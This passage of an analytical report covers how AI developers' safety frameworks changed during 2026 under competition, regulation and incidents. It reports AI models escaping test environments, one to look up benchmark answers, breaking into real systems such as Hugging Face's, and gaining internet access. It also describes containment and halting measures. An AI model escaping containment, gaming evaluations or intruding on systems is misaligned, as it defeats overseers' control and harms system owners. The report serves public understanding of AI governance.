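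Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent every accident either. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online, but US closed models also broke into real systems, including Hugging Face's, during tests that year.

### Whether outside pressure is changing Chinese developers

Within about three months of K3's release, Zhipu had delayed a model for safety testing and Moonshot had removed hacking data from another. Both had also published measurements of their models' hacking ability. Neither company seems to have done as much for its previous model.

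Outside pressure may have contributed. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks, and the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. US developers of closed models were warning about Chinese open models, and Washington was debating a ban. All of this happened early enough to influence both companies. Zhipu's use of selected security partners resembles Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April, so Zhipu may have copied that approach.

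Other events came too late to explain the changes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a warning about open models with strong hacking skills on 17 August, three days after Zhipu announced its delay. China proposed its export rules only about a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. Most of the training must have been over by then, although Moonshot may have known the rules were coming.

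The companies may also have reacted to their own test results. Zhipu wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had surprised it, and K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's test. Even a developer with no critics might hesitate to publish such a model, if only because a serious attack using it could lead the developer's government to restrict open releases.

Neither company sacrificed much. Zhipu lost two weeks, during which it could already sell access to the model, and Moonshot gave up some performance on a skill that most of its customers don't need. Both still published the weights. Stronger evidence of a change would be a Chinese developer keeping a model private because it had failed a safety test, or outside testers finding that the next Kimi or GLM model refused to build exploits for strangers.

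## How competition has changed the leading developers' safety rules

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all written in their published safety frameworks that their precautions may depend on what other developers do. Some of these clauses let a company take fewer precautions when a rival is careless, while others commit it to take more when its rivals are careful or far behind.

### Clauses about rivals

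In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote into its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its own adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

OpenAI was more specific two months later. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would have to:

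- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks.

The condition about overall risk is hard to meet while a closed model is more capable than any unprotected open one, because dropping the closed model's safeguards would still help criminals. It becomes easier to meet as open models catch up, since criminals would gain nothing from the closed model once an open one is as capable. The promise to stay more protective than the rival would then require little, because an open-weight rival may have almost no working safeguards.

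OpenAI could arguably have used the clause already. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. By June, anyone could download Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short hacking tasks and rarely refused them. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment publicly and doesn't appear to have announced one, so it has probably never used the clause.

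### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic changed its rules more than the others did. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

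Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives the same reason at more length. It describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do.

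Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Its own plans promise ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of Claude's behaviour and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

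An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead |
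| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with a careless competitor. A single open-weight developer could create such a race. A developer that publishes its weights can't make the argument for containment, because that argument has to cover stolen weights. If an open model came close to the threshold, Anthropic would no longer have to wait until its safety matched that of its more careful rivals. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

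Anthropic may also justify a release by arguing that other developers' models already pose much of the same risk. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. This is a better check than OpenAI's because people other than the chief executive must agree.

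Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it has a highly capable model, but it may be close to having one. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose about as much in the five months to November as it used to in a year. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it compares the current pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. In July it clarified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

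The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth much. That goes too far, since a public promise at least lets people see when a developer backs away from it, but Anthropic kept its 2023 pledge only until it thought that doing so might hurt the company.

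### The pauses at OpenAI

The developers nevertheless slowed down several times in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal hacking test, and the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

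On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes what it changed. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a model is safe), and it reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

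Most of these rules protect against OpenAI's own models getting out of control. A rival's carelessness is no reason to relax them, because an escaped model would do damage regardless of what other developers had published. But a pause still gives competitors time to catch up. The 11-day pause in September was about a sixth of the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier at its release.

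### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

The delay will probably do little to slow AI progress. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues while the training run is delayed, and Anthropic's staff can still use their existing models for it.

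Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. This could matter more because the wait would recur with every such model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The waits would total 84 days over six generations of models, but the delay is much shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

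Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland says even that would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The mathematician Olle Häggström dismissed the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near a cliff.

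These estimates measure how much time the steps gain, but Amodei said the training delay was mainly for better security and alignment. If the six-week delay prevented a theft of the weights, it would be worth far more than a gain of two or three days. Outsiders can't check this yet, because Anthropic hasn't shown which defences it could build only by delaying training.

The steps don't seem to have worried investors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Anthropic had released the top-scoring Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it was well placed to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had similarly noted of Amodei's September essay that Amodei was proposing to slow a race he was winning. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives make AI's risks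 worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made support for such limits company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

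Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log pₜ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives 25% has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

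Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The Chinese models support Kaplan's point about capability. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each share a base model with their predecessors, GLM-5.2 and K3, but are far better at hacking. Under a limit on the base models' perplexity, each pair would have counted as equally capable. A limit on the finished models' perplexity might not work either, because training a model to act as an agent doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting ordinary text.

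Enforcement is another weakness. Anyone can calculate an open model's perplexity from its weights, but outsiders would need the developer's cooperation to do the same for a closed model. Parekh notes that OpenAI's essay names no government role or means of enforcement, whereas Amodei wants an agency that could stop a training run. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), his commentary on the essay, the education technologist Stephen Downes calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

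### What Amodei and Altman write about China and open models

Altman and Brockman see competition partly as a protection, because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. On this view, developers should keep competing below a ceiling they all accept.

Amodei worries more about who wins. He rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a September essay, he asked Washington to tighten chip controls and predicted that the measures would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). The essay also called for cooperation with China on pacing. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper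 that these positions were contradictory. China's commerce ministry also attacked the essay, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes this attack as Beijing's answer to the plan.

Amodei's position is consistent if a larger lead gives the United States both time for safety work and more leverage in negotiations. But China has little reason to join an agreement proposed by someone who also wants China to fall further behind. Lifland would seek an agreement before a larger lead. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it only if negotiations failed.

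Amodei is less worried about open weights than about the Chinese state. In July, Anthropic published his view that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. He wrote that safety tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thought China's cooperation might be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too.

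### How US rules treat closed and open models

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers have good reason to join the voluntary framework if they know the government can take their models off the market. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

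The framework reportedly leaves out open models. This is hard to check because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in November. If the reports are right, the framework delays closed developers but not open ones. A closed model that would have come out 64 days before a matching open one would have a lead of only 34 days if a review held it back for the full 30 days. The lead would shrink less if the review overlapped with the developer's own tests, or if the open developer couldn't catch up without using the closed model's outputs.

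Even a rule that applied to every model would be easier to enforce on closed ones, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. US export controls also generally don't cover publicly available information. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that restricted the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models but exempted published weights. It withdrew the rule that May.

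Washington examines open models. CAISI and UK AISI tested K3 together shortly before Moonshot published the weights, but CAISI had no power to delay the release. In the summer, Washington considered and rejected a ban, which would have heavily favoured closed developers by removing the cheap alternative that limits their prices. The government could instead require US companies that host open models to filter requests or wait for a test result, but this would have little effect on models that people can run themselves.

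Both leading closed developers now ask for binding rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal system that builds on state safety laws and gives CAISI the main role. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a training run as well as a release. Blocking a training run would work in much the same way for open and closed models, because officials would act before there were any weights to publish. But the law would work only in countries that adopted it, and most leading open-weight developers are in China.

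In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz supports Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also agrees that obeying safety rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Liability weighs more on closed developers, because a victim may find it hard to sue a Chinese company over a copy of its open model that someone else altered and ran.

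### Compute thresholds in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue is $17 billion, so the law relies mostly on publicity to enforce compliance.

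The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. They must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the exemption ends and its provider has the same duties as a closed developer, including testing the model, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act also covers Chinese companies that offer models in the EU.

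Some open developers may not qualify for the exemption. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't free and open-source if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot's K3 licence requires such an agreement from large hosts, so it probably doesn't meet the definition. DeepSeek's licences should meet it because they are permissive.

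Both laws use training compute to decide which models face the strictest rules. California's law covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its main duties apply only if their annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion weights for each, which comes to

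6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, yet the model it came from was trained with a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models are larger, and some may exceed the EU's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold.

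Compute thresholds favour developers that get good results from few chips, which in practice often means Chinese developers of open models. Legislators did not intend this. They chose compute because it is easy to measure before a model is finished, and at the time the most capable models also used the most compute. Distillation weakens that connection, since a student model can gain ability from a model trained with another developer's compute.

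The EU's rules also place a burden on open developers that closed ones can avoid. Open developers can't repair a model after release, so a strict regulator might demand more evidence from them beforehand. Under the present rules, open models seem to have a larger advantage in the United States, where the government has shown that it can withdraw a closed model overnight.

### What caused each change

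Companies' explanations for changing their safety rules warrant some caution. A company may say it loosened a rule because of competitors when the reason was its budget, or that it tightened one on principle when the reason was an accident. The timing and content of each change help to test these explanations.

| Change | Best-supported cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's clauses about rivals, early 2025 | Competition | They depend directly on what other developers do |
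| Anthropic's narrower security standard, May 2025 | Cost | Anthropic first had to meet the standard eight days later |
| Anthropic's dropped pause pledge, February 2026 | Competition, and probably cost | New promises that depend on competitors replaced it |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Regulation | OpenAI wrote it to explain how it meets new laws |
| OpenAI's pauses and rewritten rules, August to November 2026 | Incidents | Each pause followed a model reaching systems or networks outside its tests |
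| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Earlier incidents, indirectly | Amodei had told companies to learn from the Hugging Face attack |

In 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the standard that its more dangerous models had to meet. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get past its safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Competition may have discouraged the company from delaying the release, but there is no sign that a rival's security practices affected the decision.

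The appendix about competitors is good evidence that Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pledge was sincere. If Anthropic had only wanted to save money, it wouldn't have needed to promise delays for when it leads or its rivals are careful. But those promises apply only to highly capable models, while the old pledge applied at every level of danger. Competition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up the pledge for less capable models even when its rivals are careful, so it probably also wanted more freedom and lower costs.

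The clearest effect of regulation on developers' safety rules is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers what California and the EU require. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond those requirements. Companies have also influenced regulation, as GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

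Anthropic's training delay is the hardest change to explain. Amodei denies that an incident caused it, and nobody has reported one that would explain it. But in September he cited the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for slowing down, and wrote that every developer should act as if its own models had carried it out. Anthropic had also disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. These events are the most likely reason for the higher standard, and Anthropic's lead made that standard easier to meet.

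Public pressure may have contributed too. On 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay on pacing, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because, he said, neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). The delay could also help Anthropic influence the new Congress, in which Democrats plan to propose AI laws. Saving money is a weaker explanation, despite Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss, because the company would still have to pay for computing power it had already committed to buy.

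Rivalry with Anthropic may explain the timing of OpenAI's proposal for shared limits better than it explains the proposal itself. The proposal came out within hours of Amodei's second essay, but Pachocki had suggested the idea a week earlier, and OpenAI had by then paused twice because of its own models' behaviour.
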